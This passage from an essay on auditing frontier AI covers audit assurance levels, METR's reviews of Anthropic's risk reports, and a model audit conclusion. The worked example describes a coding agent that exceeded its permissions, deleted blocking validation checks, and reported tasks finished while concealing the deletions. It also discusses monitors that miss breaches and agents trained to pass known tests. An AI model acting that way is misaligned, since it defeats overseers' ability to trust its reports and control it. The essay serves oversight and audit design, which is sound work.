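Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general, because auditors can already do it. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of that year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and better protection for trade secrets. Large developers can easily afford either audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit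 $1 million or more.

The two higher levels depend on tools that don't yet work at scale. An AAL-3 auditor would need to account for the company's computing power well enough to detect an undisclosed training run, which is technically difficult. AAL-4 would require hardware that can prove what it has run, several audit teams that share no dependencies, and probably a government's involvement. The proposal calls AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible for now. It suggests that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

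The levels would be an improvement, because most readers currently cannot tell a three-week test from a long investigation. But the levels have several weaknesses.

The levels are based on what an auditor received and how long the auditor stayed, not directly on how often the auditor finds faults. Two auditors could both work at AAL-2 even if one finds far more planted faults than the other, so a report should give the auditor's record in known-answer trials next to the level.

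The levels also bundle kinds of access that could be granted separately. The auditor found the 400 deletions by searching records of internal use. The summary of AAL-2 lists samples of training and testing logs but doesn't mention such records, and continuous monitoring of how models behave appears only at AAL-3. Yet searching a million saved records takes no new technology. A developer could therefore cite AAL-2 as the agreed goal and decline to share its most useful evidence.

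Finally, people may mistake the assurance level for a grade of the developer's safety. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A developer that advertised "an AAL-2 audit" without the result would be telling customers only that the audit was fairly thorough.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. They are the best public record of an outside body repeatedly assessing a developer's argument about misalignment and related risks. METR mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about how large the risk was, but often disagreed about whether Anthropic had justified them.

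*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 carried a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. METR agreed with the assessment. Anthropic also argued that the assessment would apply to future models within a stated scope.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It found the evidence generally clear but thought several supporting claims were weak. METR was confident partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

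Anthropic did not have those weeks of experience when it released Opus 4.6 in February. METR's review could therefore reassure a customer who asked in March whether the model was likely to cause a catastrophe, but it would have been much less reassuring to a board member who asked whether Anthropic had known enough to release it.

METR disagreed more sharply in May, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued there that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states that the report does not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared later.

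The distinction matters because a developer is likely to reuse the argument for its next model, and a weak argument won't protect that model even if events happened to turn out well this time. In an accountant's terms, METR's two findings are something like an unqualified conclusion on the risk and an adverse one on the argument about it. An auditor should report them separately, since readers will otherwise remember only the reassuring one.

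Anthropic published its next risk report in August. By then it had raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026). METR reviewed two sections of the report and had very different levels of access for each.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on Anthropic's internal report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A heading in thezvi summarizes METR's position as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. A review on these terms can find flaws in an argument but can't verify the facts behind it.

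METR had far more information when it reviewed the section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, was part of a larger investigation in which Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

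The risk can be low even when a warning threshold has been crossed, because a developer sets such a threshold so that it can act before the risk becomes high. Readers who noticed only METR's agreement that the risk was low would have missed the finding that called for action. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further, saying that on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic appears to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

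METR estimated in its companion report that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before (range about 1.3 to 3 times). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

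McCandlish may well be right about that danger. METR could at least say whether its findings depended heavily on redacted information, so readers know where they are relying on its word.

METR also dealt well with its findings going out of date. It reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report and promised to update its review if the public text changed in ways that affected its opinions (METR, 2026). The November review gives the date of the models it covers, which was almost four months earlier. By November, METR had already evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

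### A model conclusion

The coding agent's auditor once accepted the developer's claim, on the strength of a quiet monitor. A replacement for that conclusion could be quite short:

> The developer claimed that version 4 of its coding agent exceeded its permissions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 internal tasks between 1 April and 30 June. In our opinion, this claim is false, and we withdraw our earlier conclusion. We found 400 breaches in 1 million tasks, when the claim allowed no more than 99. The developer's claim that there were no serious breaches is also false. Our definition of a serious breach includes concealment, and in at least one case the agent deleted a check and told the employee that the task was finished without mentioning the deletion. The developer promised an alignment review before every release but did not keep this promise last year. We found exceptions in five of 30 releases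 drawn at random from 120, and nine of 14 releases labelled "minor fix" had no review. In one release with complete paperwork, the agent had failed seven of 500 tests, above the developer's limit of five. We examined version 4 with its usual tools, instructions and monitoring, as the developer's own staff used it, and did not examine customers' sessions or other models. The true number of breaches may be higher, because we searched all the records only for deleted checks, and we estimate that the monitor misses 60% of breaches. Our 30,000 clean test runs included no task in which a check blocked the agent. The developer redacted one passage describing how its monitor works. We have read the passage and consider the redaction justified, and our conclusions do not depend on it. Readers should not use these rates to predict the agent's behaviour after the developer retrains it, gives it new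 tools, changes its permissions or monitor, or assigns it substantially different work.

The finding about April to June doesn't expire, because nothing the developer does later can change what the agent did then, but it eventually stops being a useful guide to the agent's future behaviour. These conditions are even more important for an unqualified conclusion, since a developer will want to keep quoting it.

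The conclusion gives reasonable assurance that the claim is false, even though the monitor is poor and the tests had a gap. The auditor needs much less evidence to refute a limit than to confirm one, and a hundred confirmed breaches would have been enough to refute this one.

### Acting on a failed claim

The developer's managers have to fix the agent, and they should name one person responsible and set a deadline. The board should check that they do it. In the meantime, someone with authority over the product has to decide whether employees can keep using version 4. This is a governance decision, so the auditor shouldn't make it. Customers, insurers and regulators decide for themselves what the finding means for them.

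A developer may also dispute a finding or leave it unresolved. After METR's November findings, McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress, including where it stands against its scaling policy. That is a sensible response, but Anthropic is still the one judging whether it has crossed its own threshold. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the company's risk reports, but thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust had not done so for the August report.

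Retesting is difficult because a developer that knows the test can train the agent to pass it. The auditor could write 2,000 tasks in which a validation check blocks the agent, give the developer half and keep the rest secret. The secret half should include different ways of cheating the check, such as loosening it, skipping it or altering the data to pass it.

Version 4 deleted 1 in 25 of the checks that blocked it, which would be about 40 in each half of 1,000 tasks. If version 5 cheats in two of the 1,000 tasks the developer has seen and 30 of the 1,000 it hasn't, the developer has mostly taught the agent to recognise the published tasks. If the agent cheats about twice in each half, the fix probably works beyond the published tasks.

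Secret tests become less reliable with reuse, because each time the developer learns that a version has failed, it learns something about the tests, even if it never sees them. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely, just as repeated audits do. The auditor should therefore report how many versions the developer submitted and write new tests after a few attempts.

The auditor then returns to real use, and now needs 75,000 tasks without a confirmed breach to support the claim. If a check blocks the agent in 1 task in 100, the agent would be blocked about 750 times. An agent with the old fault would delete about 30 of those checks, and a monitor that caught 40% of the deletions would raise about 12 alerts. If the monitor raises none, and the auditor has confirmed with planted examples that the monitor now detects deleted checks, the auditor has good evidence that the old fault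 is gone.

### Checking the auditors

In this example, the auditor published a wrong conclusion, then corrected it because an employee happened to notice a deleted check. Customers can't count on that kind of luck, so somebody needs to review auditors' work.

At present hardly anyone checks the auditors. METR's access depends on company policies, and Mother Jones describes the arrangement as far from the standards of independence that apply to bank examiners. METR has been candid about its own problems. In August it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. But customers have only METR's word for this, and another auditor may be less forthcoming.

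Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme, with tiers of certification and endorsements for specialities. A customer could then see whether an auditor was qualified to test a model's behaviour or only to review a company's security. Accreditation would require more of auditors than the registration that California lawmakers have considered.

One proposal would create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to register, inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final approval from the government.

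In the coding agent's case, inspectors from such a body could have reviewed how the auditor measured the monitor's catch rate, and might have noticed that the planted breaches included no deleted checks. They could also repeat a random sample of the auditor's work, as the researchers did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

One practical objection is that there are too few auditors to exclude any. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organisation is struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Strict entry requirements could leave a few established organisations with all the work. Inspecting completed audits would exclude fewer newcomers than requiring long experience beforehand.

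The more fundamental objection is that nobody yet knows how to do these audits well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. She argues that companies don't make structured claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly check, and that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If regulators wrote today's methods into a standard, auditors could go on following it long after models had learned to game its tests.

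Manheim and colleagues argue that producing more and more auditing standards can do harm, because the standards are inconsistent and people ignore them. But they conclude that AI needs a permanent board that keeps revising auditing methods as the technology changes. A board could still be slow. It could also come under the influence of the companies it affects, so it would need independent funding and members who don't work for developers.

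A board could already require auditors to disclose who paid them, count the audits that developers chose not to publish, describe important redactions and report how often they find planted faults. It should be more careful with rules about methods. If a board had required 30,000 clean runs on fixed scenarios, the coding agent's auditor would have complied and still missed all 400 deletions. A rule like that should lapse after a year unless the board can identify faults that auditors found by following it.
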